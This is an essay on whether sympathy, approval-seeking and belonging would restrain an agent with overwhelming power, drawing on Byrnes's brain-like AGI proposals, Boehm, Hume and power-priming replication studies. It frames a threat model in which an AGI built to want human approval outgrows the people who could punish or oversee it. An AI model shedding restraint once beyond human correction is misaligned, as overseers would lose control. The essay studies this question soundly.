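# Do Social Instincts Still Restrain an Agent with Overwhelming Power?

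## The question, the drives and the kinds of power

Social instincts are the inborn human motives that concern other people. Most people hate to see a friend in pain, enjoy admiration and dread exclusion, and these feelings help keep them decent where no law or contract applies. An old question about tyrants is whether these feelings would still restrain someone whom nobody could punish, leave, replace or find out.

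A woman promises to water her neighbour's tomatoes while he is in hospital. The week turns out hot and she would rather not bother, but she does it. She can picture his face at the sight of the dead plants, she does not want him to think badly of her, the rest of the street would hear about it, and she needs him to take in her parcels. Suppose instead that she could break the promise without any consequences for herself. He would blame blight and never learn the truth, he could do nothing to her if he did learn it, and she would never need anything from him again. Many people would still water the tomatoes. The question is why, and whether the reason would last if she were permanently in that position towards everybody, in more important matters.

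The question arises for AI because some researchers look to human social drives as a model for AI motivation. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, takes them as a starting point for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical general AI that learns as the human brain does and that programmers steer by writing its reward function. *Endogenous alignment* endorses this kind of research. A brain-like AGI could become far stronger than the people whose approval its programmers had made it want.

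### The drives

A social drive is an innate source of reward or distress that depends on other people. "Reward" here means a brain signal that makes whatever led up to it more attractive next time. Eating cheese, for example, will usually cause a reward, but the cheese itself is not the reward, as Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* (2025).

The *sympathy drive*, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, makes an agent find it rewarding when someone it regards as a friend feels good, and unpleasant when that friend feels bad. The *approval drive*, which he calls Approval Reward, makes an agent find it rewarding when others feel good thinking about the agent. In the tomato example, the woman's reaction comes from sympathy if she minds her neighbour's disappointment even when he blames the blight, and from the wish for approval if she minds it only when he blames her.

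The *need to belong* is the drive to form and keep lasting relationships and to avoid exclusion. It overlaps with the approval drive, but a man who joins a choir for company and doesn't mind singing badly has a need to belong without much need for approval. Byrnes suspects that the brain circuits behind loneliness are separate from those behind sympathy and approval. If so, an agent could stop caring what others think of it and still want their company.

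The woman who waters the plants because she is a person who keeps her word has an *internalised standard*, a rule that someone keeps out of pride or self-image even when nobody is watching. Byrnes traces such standards to the approval drive. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he argues that the drive generalises from real encounters to imagined ones, so that people come to feel a friend's approval or disapproval even when the friend is absent. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* proposes a more specialised "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms for learning the rules of one's surroundings, obeying them and punishing those who break them.

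Three abilities are easy to confuse with the drives and with one another. *Perspective-taking* is working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels, as when someone wonders whether a friend can see the moon from where she is standing. *Empathy* is feeling something of what the other person feels, as when a listener's stomach tightens because a colleague has frozen at the lectern. *Compassion* is concern for someone who suffers, with a wish to help. A nurse can have it for a frightened patient without being frightened herself. A swindler needs a good deal of perspective-taking, but empathy and compassion would hinder him. Byrnes complains that sympathy, empathy and compassion have dozens of incompatible technical definitions, so two experiments on "empathy" may well have measured different things.

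### How one circuit could produce two drives

Byrnes proposed a mechanism for sympathy and approval in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he has since revised as a preprint (2026). He divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum learn within a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem follow rules fixed in the genome and issue the rewards. The difficulty is that the second part has no built-in way to interpret activity in the first. The thought that a friend is upset is one unlabelled pattern of activity among a vast number in the cortex, yet the brainstem somehow responds to it.

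In Byrnes's account, the process begins with crude inborn detectors. A face, a voice or a human gait triggers a signal meaning "this is a person", and with learning, the thought of an absent friend comes to trigger it too. When the signal fires, attention to one's own bodily state lapses for a fraction of a second. The cortex is still occupied with the friend, so if the idea of stress is active at that moment, it most likely concerns her stress. The brain has already learned, from years of experiencing its own stress, to translate that idea into a signal the brainstem can use. The brainstem therefore receives information about how the friend seems to feel, but not about what she sees or believes. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to other people's apparent feelings.

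Two further settings turn the reading into a reward. Byrnes draws this as diagrams; as a rough formula it comes to

reward ≈ *f* × *a* × *v*

where *v* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is arousal, a brief jolt of alertness that tracks how much seems to hang on the encounter. With a friend, her pleasure is pleasant and her misery unpleasant. With an enemy the sign flips, and the result is spite. For *a*, Byrnes compares a neighbour with a boss: one can feel equally warm towards both and still react much more strongly to the boss's mood.

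Nothing in the formula refers to oneself, so the approval drive comes from when the circuit fires. It fires most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with us, turns to face us or walks up and says hello, and at those moments they are thinking about us. So in such encounters, the circuit mostly rewards us when the other person feels good *while thinking of us*. Over a childhood, this produces a wish to be liked and admired. Sympathy develops from the occasions when the circuit fires while the other person is thinking about something else. People differ in which occasions move them, so the same circuit can give one person a strong desire for admiration and rather little concern for others' welfare, and another person the reverse.

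The term most relevant to power is *a*. Byrnes asks why some people stir more arousal than others, and his answers include height (a tall person could beat one up) and whether the person is in a position to affect one's life. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but was indifferent to that of a visiting four-year-old who idolised him. If this is right, an agent will feel little sympathy for people who can do nothing to it, and little wish for their approval. But Byrnes thinks affection raises the stakes too, because a friend can hurt someone who adores her, whatever her position in the world. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, another proposal that links a human social drive to AI, starts from the observation that pleasing even a total stranger often feels good in itself, which suggests that pleasing people can be rewarding even when the stakes are low.

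All of this is conjecture, and nobody has observed the circuit. Byrnes describes its cell groups as hypothesised and his specific examples of social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He also concedes that the brain could just as well have had two, three or seven circuits for the same behaviour.

Several accounts support the existence of the drives themselves, and neither these accounts nor the argument about power requires a single brain circuit. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology, which reviews work by many researchers, holds that pride evolved to make people pursue what makes others value and respect them, when the sacrifice is reasonable. According to Schaumberg and Skowronek (2022), in *Shame broadcasts social norms*, shame signals both a threat of losing value in other people's eyes and a painful gap between who one is and who one would like to be. The philosophical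 paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history.

### Power and status

*Power* is control over outcomes that matter to others, when they do not have equal control in return. *Status* is respect and admiration that others give and can withdraw. A border guard has power over travellers but may have little status, while a retired violinist may have status but little power. The difference matters because people with status still depend on others' regard, while people who gain enough power no longer need it.

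Ordinary speech doesn't clearly separate being admired from being feared, partly because "high status" can mean either. Psychologists call the first prestige and the second dominance. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggests that people pursue dominance because of a separate innate drive to feel feared. Power provides many opportunities to satisfy that drive, so a powerful person may have a new temptation as well as fewer restraints.

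Power also comes in grades. *Overwhelming power* is power over people who cannot punish, leave, replace or find out the holder, and on whom the holder does not depend. Each of those five conditions can hold or fail separately:

| | Manager | Ruler without courts or elections | Overwhelming power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they punish the holder? | Yes, by complaint or lawsuit | Only by revolt or assassination | No |
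| Can they leave? | Yes, by resigning | Sometimes, by exile | No |
| Can they replace the holder? | Through the owners or the board | Only by a coup | No |
| Can they find out what the holder does? | Often | In part; the court knows a good deal | No |
| Does the holder depend on them? | Yes, for their work | Yes, for soldiers, taxes and officials | No |

A ruler's power is more like a manager's than it appears, because he needs people to carry out his orders, and some of those people are armed. Humans come closer to the power in the last column in small domains, such as over an infant or a farm animal, although other adults may still be watching. Applying evidence from managers and kings to an agent with overwhelming power therefore requires some extrapolation.

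### The argument

The worry about overwhelming power can be put as four premises.

1. Sympathy and the wish for approval restrain people.
2. These drives act only under certain conditions: attention to others, dependence on their opinion, and a chance of being found out.
3. Power weakens those conditions.
4. Overwhelming power removes them.

It would follow that the drives would not restrain an agent with overwhelming power.

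The first premise describes only a tendency, because both drives can also lead people to do harm. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would lead a very capable agent to drug everyone into bliss against their will, and that a plain desire for approval makes people lie and flatter. He argues that in humans, the main check on the sympathetic impulse is the pride and respect for others' wishes that grow out of the approval drive. Losing only one of the drives could therefore be worse than it sounds.

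Much of the support for the second premise comes from everyday experience. Byrnes lists several ways in which sympathy can fail to arise. People may not be paying attention, may not see the sufferer as a person, may see an enemy or somebody unimportant, or may wrongly believe that the sufferer is doing fine. He adds that people have a motive to bring these failures about, because another person's pain is unpleasant and looking away is the easiest way to relieve the discomfort. But the premise combines conditions that belong to different drives. Sympathy needs attention but does not obviously need any chance of discovery. The woman who pictures her neighbour's disappointment feels bad whether or not he will ever know whom to blame. The chance of being found out matters mainly for the approval drive, and even that drive might not need it if the person has internalised a standard.

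Psychologists can test the third premise experimentally by comparing people with more and less power. They cannot create the conditions of the fourth, which depends heavily on the definition of overwhelming power. By that definition, the agent cannot be found out and does not depend on others materially. He can still attend to the people in his power, however, and the definition leaves open whether he still wants the good opinion of people he has no use for. Someone can therefore accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, holding that overwhelming power leaves sympathy more or less intact but removes the external supports for the approval drive.

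Byrnes presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that the approval drive can "wring some cooperation out of groups of people with comparable power" but can't do more than that, because it restrains people through the thought of getting caught. The optimist replies that pride in one's own honesty is a different motive from fear of exposure. Byrnes takes a position between the two. He thinks that some motives do survive extreme imbalances of power, but that they arise only in a certain kind of setup and never automatically.

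## Whether social drives were shaped for dealings between near-equals

According to the second premise, sympathy and the wish for approval act only under certain conditions, such as dependence on other people's opinion. One evolutionary argument for this is that if the wish for approval spread among our ancestors because disapproval was dangerous, it may have little effect on someone whom disapproval doesn't endanger. This argument relies on a historical claim about how our ancestors lived and on a weaker psychological inference from what a drive was once good for to how it behaves now.

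### How a wish for approval could pay

In a band of thirty hunter-gatherers, one man might kill an antelope and hide the best meat before the others arrive. He would eat well that night but suffer for it later.

A woman who saw him hide meat tells her sister, and within days the whole band knows, including everybody he might want to hunt with. If a hunting party has room for one more, the hunters choose a man who shares. The meat-hider hunts alone more often, and since large game is partly a matter of luck, he goes hungry on nights when a sharer would be eating somebody else's kill. If he keeps hiding meat, the band may stop feeding him or move camp without him. If he threatens the others, they can confront him together, which is much safer for each of them than doing it alone.

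As a rough formula, let *g* be what he gains by hiding the meat, *p* the chance that the others find out, and *L* the value of everything they would then do to him or stop doing for him. Sharing is the better policy when

*p* × *L* > *g*

Among people of similar strength who need one another's help, *L* is large. *L* shrinks if one person can take the others' food by force or doesn't need it, and *p* shrinks if that person can keep secrets. For an agent with overwhelming power, the left-hand side is zero.

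But someone who calculated their own advantage and had no social feelings could follow this formula as well as anyone. It explains why decent behaviour would have been advantageous, but not yet why people want to be liked.

### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, gave group punishment a central place in human politics. He wanted to explain why people in small independent communities seem to live as political equals, when the African great apes and human kingdoms and states all have marked hierarchies. Other anthropologists had mostly explained this by circumstances, such as nomads being unable to accumulate much property. Boehm objected that settled gardeners and herders can be egalitarian too. He concluded that followers deliberately create equality by dominating their leaders, an arrangement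 he called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*.

Boehm's survey drew on ethnographies of 48 small-scale societies, ranging from nomadic bands to settled communities. The sanctions begin with public opinion, criticism and ridicule. If a would-be chief still gives orders, people ignore them. If he persists, they may depose him, desert him or kill him. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed "extremely aggressive men". The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to another group's vengeance party. Boehm set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who removed aggressive men by killing supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they consciously chose victims for their aggression.

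He also observed that a community can easily kill a bully who has no bodyguards or loyal police. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, even a single aggrieved man could kill a bully by stealth at little risk. An agent with overwhelming power would not face these dangers.

In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, Boehm (2000) notes that humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all show dispositions to dominate and to submit, so he thinks their common ancestor probably had them too. People also resent being dominated. Teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville summarize his view as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." In egalitarian bands, the resentful majority keeps the ambitious few in check, but hierarchy returns if the majority relaxes. Boehm therefore did not infer that humans are egalitarian by nature.

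This supports the pessimist, since the bully's restraint comes mainly from the people around him. But Boehm later argued, in *Moral Origins* (2012), that generations of such punishment also favoured people with a conscience, who adopted the group's rules as their own and so stayed out of trouble. If he is right, external punishment helped produce a form of restraint that can work without it.

### Unequal foragers

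Boehm assumed that recent nomadic bands resemble those of the Late Pleistocene, the period from about 129,000 to 11,500 years ago. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, consider recent bands a poor guide to that period because farmers and states occupied many of the richest coasts and river valleys and changed the lives of the remaining foragers. The !Kung are the usual example of primeval equality, but early reports suggest that their leaders inherited the position and that visitors were expected to ask before taking water. These leaders lost much of their importance after farming and herding peoples moved in and Tswana headmen took control of the land.

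Where food was plentiful and predictable, foragers often built much less equal societies. The Calusa of southern Florida grew very little and lived mostly on fish and other aquatic food. A hereditary ruler governed their fifty to sixty villages and collected tribute. Some other settled foragers kept slaves. Singh and Glowacki list foragers in 34 regions who moved little, many of whom also had unequal societies. They criticize Boehm for leaving such peoples out of the database of 150 societies he later compiled to represent the Late Pleistocene.

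Even a few rich places could have held many people. Singh and Glowacki imagine a landscape of 500 patches of equal size. If people live as sparsely as the !Kung in 499 of them, and at the highest density known among New Guinean foragers in the last, that one patch holds about a quarter of the population.

The evidence that Pleistocene societies were unequal is mostly indirect. Singh and Glowacki point to 27 African sites, between about 130,000 and 40,000 years old, where people exploited rich and reliable food. They infer social rank there from how later foragers lived in similar surroundings. The lavish burials that suggest inherited wealth are mainly European and less than about 35,000 years old, and archaeologists still argue over their meaning. In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, Wengrow and Graeber (2015) argue that Ice Age hunter-gatherers deliberately alternated between hierarchy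 and equality, and link this to the strong seasonal changes of the time.

If Singh and Glowacki are right, our ancestors did not deal only with near-equals, but inequality is a long way from overwhelming power. One explanation they discuss for inequality is that a faction controls the best fishing ground and makes others pay to use it. The faction can raise the price only until the others would do better to leave or fight, so it still has to care whether they stay, though slaves had far less choice. Even egalitarian bands were not equal in every respect, as Boehm was describing relations between adults and set aside domination within families. At least one social drive, parental care, must have evolved for a very unequal relationship.

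The two sides agree that humans also have a drive for dominance. Singh and Glowacki note that people try to dominate one another even in egalitarian bands, which is why these bands need strict rules against bullying. They think this drive is easier to explain if some ancestral societies rewarded it. Boehm traces the drive to the apes and considers humans just as inclined toward hierarchy as they are.

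Zeng, Cheng and Henrich warn in *Dominance in humans* that people can mistake some signs of dominance for prestige. A frightening man may therefore receive deference that looks much like admiration. If he can't tell the difference either, he could fully satisfy his wish for approval without behaving any better.

### The need to belong and the sociometer

The case for a need to belong relies less on any particular picture of prehistory. Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, reviewed a large body of research and argued that people have a basic need for frequent, mostly pleasant contact within a stable bond in which each person cares about the other's welfare.

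Much of Baumeister and Leary's evidence concerns how easily people form bonds and how reluctantly they end them. When experimenters at a summer camp divided boys who had been strangers into two groups, the boys soon became loyal to their own group. Members of temporary training groups resist the ending and promise to stay in touch. Exclusion tends to make people anxious and lonely, and people without close ties have worse health on average, although ill health can also lead people to lose friends. Baumeister and Leary's evolutionary explanation is that groups shared food, defended themselves and helped raise children, so loners left fewer descendants.

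They also argued that the need has a limit. People who have enough close relationships become less eager for new ones, and a new relationship can partly make up for a lost one. An agent with overwhelming power and a dozen close friends might therefore not need the affection of the millions of other people it controls. But people want *mutual* concern, which even a king can't get by force. If he needs others to care about him, he has a reason to treat at least a few of them well.

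According to Leary's *sociometer theory*, self-esteem is a gauge of how much other people value and accept us, and a drop in it feels unpleasant so that we act before they exclude us. Leary, Tambor, Terdal and colleagues (1995) tested the theory in *Self-Esteem as an Interpersonal Monitor*. In one experiment, they told participants that they would work with a group or alone, and that either the other members' preferences or a random draw had decided this. Participants whom the others had supposedly rejected felt worse about themselves, but those excluded by chance did not. The practical result was the same in both cases, so the hurt came from the apparent judgement.

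*The Invalidity of Disclaimers about the Effects of Social Feedback on Self-Esteem* (Leary, Gallagher, Fors and colleagues, 2003) found that approval and disapproval affected the self-esteem even of people who claimed not to care what others think. However, self-esteem may be a less sensitive gauge of rejection than the theory suggests. *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem* (Blackhart, Nelson, Knowles and colleagues, 2009) pooled 192 studies and found that acceptance raised self-esteem, but rejected people had about the same self-esteem as neutral controls.

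If self-esteem does track acceptance, it can only track the signs of acceptance that reach a person. In a small band these signs were fairly reliable, because the others could safely show their displeasure. A tyrant's courtiers can't, so his self-esteem might stay high however he behaves. He would still need acceptance, but the need would no longer help him notice when he was mistreating people.

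### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume considered the limiting case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment", whatever we did. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them, and they could own nothing except by our permission.

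Hume used "justice" chiefly to mean the rules of property and promises, and he held that these rules arise entirely because they are useful to society. If two farmers leave each other's harvests alone, both do better than they would by stealing and standing guard. But a stronger party gains nothing by accepting such a rule with creatures who can't steal or fight back. Hume expected compassion to remain because it doesn't depend on a bargain, and he called our compassion and kindness the only check on our will toward them.

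Sympathy and reciprocity usually lead to the same conduct, which makes them hard to tell apart, but Hume's example separates them. It supports the third and fourth premises for reciprocity but counts against the fourth for sympathy. The restraint left by sympathy is rather modest, though. A man can be gentle with his horse and still sell it, and he could likewise treat the weaker creatures gently and still take their land. Hume's historical example makes even gentleness look uncertain. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position as humans facing these creatures, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

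The approval drive does not fit clearly into this division. A master with nothing to fear from his servants may still want them to think he is kind. That wish could lead him to treat them better, or to punish anyone who looks unhappy.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (1990), in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*, rejected the idea that justice depends on what people can do for or to one another. He argued that a person has basic rights because of her own features, such as her needs, and keeps them even when she is too ill or disabled to contribute. This is a persuasive account of what the strong owe the weak, but Hume could accept that many people feel this way and still ask what would make the strong meet these obligations. Buchanan's principle restrains only an agent who has adopted it. Some people clearly have adopted something like it. A trustee, for example, may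 look after an orphan's money scrupulously although the child will never check the accounts. But most trustees grew up among people who could punish them, and courts can still do so.

### From origin to present behaviour

Even if the wish for approval spread because disapproval was dangerous, it need not disappear along with the danger. Sugar was once scarce and valuable, and people still enjoy it when they have plenty of food, just as couples who use contraception still want sex.

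Byrnes has a specific reason to expect the same of approval. He points out that a perfect planner would not need an approval drive, because it could seek people's good opinion only when that was useful. Humans, however, often fail to do things they know will be useful. People who can't feel pain know that injuries are harmful, yet they are often very careless. Pain protects everyone else because it hurts at once. Similarly, someone who likes being liked for its own sake will keep up friendships that a schemer would neglect through laziness or oversight. The drawback is that the drive keeps working where it brings no advantage. So the condition *p* × *L* > *g* may have held often enough among our ancestors for the drive to spread, without anyone's present wish to be liked depending on it. On this view, a man who seizes absolute power would still want people to like him.

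However, people can value something for itself and still want it only under some conditions. Hunger is innate, and hardly anyone eats dinner in order to survive, yet a large meal turns hunger off. Power could turn off the wish for approval in the same way. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for this, since he proposes that arousal is weaker towards people who can't affect our lives.

The more unequal prehistoric societies were, the more plausible it is that people evolved to switch from seeking approval while they were weak to relying on fear once they were strong. In a band where nobody gained much power, such a switch would hardly have mattered. If some of our ancestors rose to be chiefs and others fell from power, selection could have favoured it. Singh and Glowacki propose that selection favoured flexible mechanisms for pursuing dominance, and they suggest a similar argument for prestige, but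 they don't describe a switch between the two.

If the wish for approval is like a taste for sugar, it should stay largely unchanged when someone rises to power. If it is like hunger, it should fade as he comes to depend less on others, and return if he loses his position. We can't tell which is true from the advantages approval gave our ancestors, because either kind of drive would have served a hunter in a band of thirty equals just as well.

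## Whether power reduces perspective-taking

Sympathy requires some grasp of what other people are going through. A sergeant who doesn't know that a recruit is homesick can't feel sorry for him about it, however kind the sergeant is. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem can respond only to how someone seems to feel. If power makes people worse at perspective-taking, it could weaken sympathy without changing the sympathy drive. That would support the third premise, that power weakens the conditions under which social drives act.

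### The experiments of 2006

The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 paper by Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and colleagues. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reports four experiments and a correlational study. The researchers used power priming, a method that makes people feel powerful for a short time. They randomly assigned undergraduates to write about an occasion when they had power over somebody else or one when somebody had power over them.

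In the first experiment, participants then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A self-oriented E, drawn as the participant would read it, looks backwards to anyone facing them. Almost three times as many people drew the self-oriented E in the high-power group as in the low-power group, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Galinsky and his colleagues concluded that the high-power group was less inclined to adopt another person's visual perspective spontaneously.

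Two further experiments tested whether people allow for what others don't know. In one, 42 undergraduates imagined a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then e-mailed the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The participants knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way to tell. The high-power group predicted that the friend would find the message less sincere, with an average rating of 3.74 compared with 4.84 in the low-power group. The high-power participants had apparently assumed that the friend shared more of their own knowledge. The other experiment found the same tendency.

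The fourth experiment used 24 photographs of faces that were happy, sad, fearful or angry. Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch* (2009) reports that high-power participants made more mistakes in naming the emotions than people who had not been primed. The test measures perspective-taking rather than empathy, since a poker player can recognise an opponent's fear without feeling any. Galinsky and his colleagues, however, took the result as a sign that power impedes empathy.

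Finally, the correlational study found that people who scored higher on a measure of power scored lower on a measure of perspective-taking. This result can't show which came first, since people who readily see the other side of an argument may be less keen to take charge.

### The replications

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada, together with an online sample. The results were very different:

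| | Participants | High-power mean | Low-power mean | Effect size *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galinsky and colleagues | 42 | 3.74 | 4.84 | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.41) |
| Ebersole and colleagues | 2,969 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. It is narrow because there were nearly three thousand participants, and its upper end is below the lower end of the original interval. An effect of 0.10 would mean a difference of about 0.16 points in the sincerity rating.

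The high-power groups in the two studies had almost identical averages. The original effect came from a low-power group whose members were unusually good at setting aside what they knew. In a sample of 42, a few careful readers could have produced that result.

The failure is unlikely to be due to bored students clicking at random, because the same participants showed a large Stroop effect, meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word when the word named a different colour. The result also did not depend on how much they wrote about their experience of power. Ebersole and colleagues had also sought the original researchers' advice on the design. However, the participants did several unrelated experiments in one session, in random order, so other tasks may have weakened the feeling of power. But if a few minutes of other tasks can remove the effect, it is hard to see how it would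 explain the behaviour of executives, who switch between tasks all day.

FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists *Many Labs 3* as the only replication and classes it as failed. The atlas omits a poster by Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, which used the letter E task. They repeated the experiment in person and ran modified versions online with American and British participants. Results leaned in the predicted direction only in the American online sample. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.33), and they called the evidence mixed.

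The odds of drawing a self-oriented E are the chance of drawing it divided by the chance of not drawing it. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same. Since the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with power priming having no effect on how people draw the letter.

They also fit a moderate effect, of a size most psychologists would be pleased to find. Swapping the groups inverts the odds ratio, so 0.55 becomes about 1.82. On the reading most favourable to Galinsky's hypothesis, power could still raise the odds of a self-oriented E by 82 percent. If 20 out of 100 low-power people drew the letter for themselves, about 31 out of 100 high-power people would.

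The interval does count against an effect as large as the original. An odds ratio is larger than the corresponding ratio of proportions. If 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other draw a self-oriented E, for example, the odds ratio is nearly 3.9. "Almost three times as many" therefore implies an odds ratio of roughly 3 or more, which lies outside the interval whichever group's odds are in the numerator. The restaurant result looks like a false positive, while the E result may be either a false positive or a large overestimate.

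### Are powerful people worse at reading others?

Judith Hall, a psychologist who studies how people read nonverbal behaviour, objected to the experiments for a different reason. She told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that nobody assigns real roles at random, and that these roles partly reflect people's skills. A teacher who quickly notices tension in a staff meeting, for example, is more likely to become head of the school. Hall added that in her own research, higher-status people were better at picking up subtle cues.

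Galinsky defended random assignment by arguing that powerful people differ from others in more than their power. For example, they often have more to think about, which an experiment can keep equal between the groups.

He and Hall were addressing separate questions. Suppose that the trainees at a company who read people best score 80 on some test and become managers, while the rest score 70. If the job then lowers each manager's score by five points, a survey will show managers at 75 and everyone else at 70. Powerful people would be the better judges of others even though power had made every one of them worse. Hall's question is what powerful people are like, but the argument about overwhelming power depends on what power does to whoever gets it. An experiment is the right way to study that if it can create anything resembling power.

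Hall later led a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. It defined power broadly, including role play, priming, social class, dominant personality and rank in a company. Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese report in *Power and Social Information Processing* that it found no overall relation between power and accuracy in judging other people's traits or states. But people with more power remembered more about others, and people of higher social class judged others more accurately.

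Some of the pooled experiments supported Galinsky. In live conversations, people assigned to the higher position read their partners less accurately, although methodological problems make this result doubtful. Live tests are also hard to interpret because the score depends on both people. A manager may score poorly, for example, because a waiter hides his irritation.

Marianne Schmid Mast, who worked with Hall on the meta-analysis, had found the opposite of Galinsky's result in three experiments of her own. In one, 76 people interacted in a high-power or low-power position. In another, 134 people saw words designed to prime high power, low power or neither. In the third, 96 people recalled a time they had felt high or low in power, or served as controls. Each time, the high-power group judged other people more accurately than the low-power group, partly because its members felt respected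 and proud.

The third of these experiments used much the same recall method as Galinsky's, so a similar writing exercise seems to have made one set of people better at reading others and another set worse. Both findings could be true, because Galinsky compared high-power participants with unprimed people in the photograph test, whereas Schmid Mast compared them with low-power participants. Power could make people worse than usual, and powerlessness worse still. But it would be strange if feeling powerless made people bad at reading faces, since subordinates have every reason to watch their superiors closely. More likely, recalling an old episode has only a weak or erratic effect.

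Schmid Mast argued in an earlier review that power alone might have "limited explanatory value" and that the kind of power matters. Her later review with Khademi and Palese supports this with several findings. Powerful people tend to look for qualities in others that would help them reach their own goals, and to assume that others share their traits and moods. However, people whose power is illegitimate need to know who is angry with them, and they recognise anger faster than people whose power is secure. People with high status also do more perspective-taking than people with high power, as one would expect if they need to keep others' respect. A sense of responsibility may matter too.

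If powerful people attend to others mainly when they need something from them or have something to fear, overwhelming power would remove much of their reason to do so. This supports the third premise better than the 2006 experiments do, but it is an extrapolation. Everyone in these studies could lose their position or needed other people's cooperation, and none of them had so much power that other people's anger couldn't affect them.

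### What power priming can show

Power priming tests whether briefly feeling in charge changes how people think, but it doesn't test the effects of going ten years without being contradicted. A student who writes about the summer she captained a hockey team controls nobody while she writes. The experimenter runs the session, and she will be an ordinary student again when she leaves. Even the power she remembers was limited, because her teammates could complain, ignore her or choose another captain.

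Writing an essay about having power may not even test the feeling of power cleanly, because the task strongly hints at the experiment's purpose and participants may act as they think powerful people should. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) investigated it in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, an online study of 1,632 people that compared priming with giving people control over resources and measured how readily they took risks.

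Khademi and colleagues found that power slightly increased risk-taking when the choice had no consequences for participants, but they found no significant effect on the two measures with real consequences. They advised researchers to avoid methods prone to demand effects and to study choices with real consequences. Their experiment did not test perspective-taking, but the restaurant question has the same weakness, because participants lose nothing by misjudging how an imaginary friend would read an e-mail.

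Experimenters can also give hints without noticing. A researcher who knows that the next participant is in the high-power group and expects self-centred behaviour may change her manner. Thandiwe Gilder and Erin Heerey investigated this in five experiments with power primes, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results*.

Replications have also cast doubt on other reported effects of feeling powerful. An earlier study had reported that feeling powerful improves people's golf and darts. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, ran two large repeats of the golf experiment and three related experiments, and concluded that power may have little or no effect on motor performance. The dispute over another experiment, in which people recalled either power over others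 or personal power, has ended less clearly. *Social and Personal Power* accepts that a replication found weaker results on stereotyping, but attributes them to an unreliable measure and argues that the replication largely supports the original.

Researchers still use the method. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* had participants write about 200 words on controlling others or being controlled, and cites earlier experiments as evidence that such exercises can reduce perspective-taking and empathic concern. *Many Labs 3* makes that a risky assumption for perspective-taking.

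Demand effects and experimenters' hints would usually produce a difference where none exists, so they are a larger problem for Galinsky's positive results and Schmid Mast's priming experiments than for the replications that found no effect. But a null result from priming is weak evidence about rulers, because holding power for thirty years might make people self-centred even if recalling it for five minutes doesn't.

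### Being unable and not bothering

In early 1997, Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, accepted a substantial pay rise while voting to cut his pilots' pay. The pilots' union called a strike, and President Clinton had to intervene. The Stanford Social Innovation Review presents Crandall as a classic case of a powerful man failing to take others' perspectives. He may have failed in this way, either because he was too busy to think about the pilots or because he tried to imagine their reaction and got it wrong. But he may also have predicted their anger quite accurately and decided that he could live with it, in which case a better understanding of the pilots would not have helped.

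The experiments don't separate inability from lack of inclination well. If asked, almost anyone can draw an E that other people can read, so a self-oriented E reveals a lack of inclination rather than ability. The photograph test comes closer to measuring ability because it asks what the face expresses, but a participant who doesn't bother to look carefully will also score badly. Paying people for correct answers would be one way to tell the difference. If the high-power group then caught up, that would suggest its members had been able to read the faces all along.

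Galinsky's later writing leans towards lack of motivation as the explanation. In *Why every great leader needs to be a great perspective taker*, Galinsky and Schweitzer (2016) describe leaders overcoming their "diminished motivation" to take other people's perspectives. Galinsky also found that powerful people whom researchers had turned into good perspective-takers handled difficult situations with more respect and fairness, so power had evidently not destroyed the ability. Kellogg Insight suggests that the change may not be a conscious decision. Someone with many responsibilities may come to think less about other people because other tasks take up their attention.

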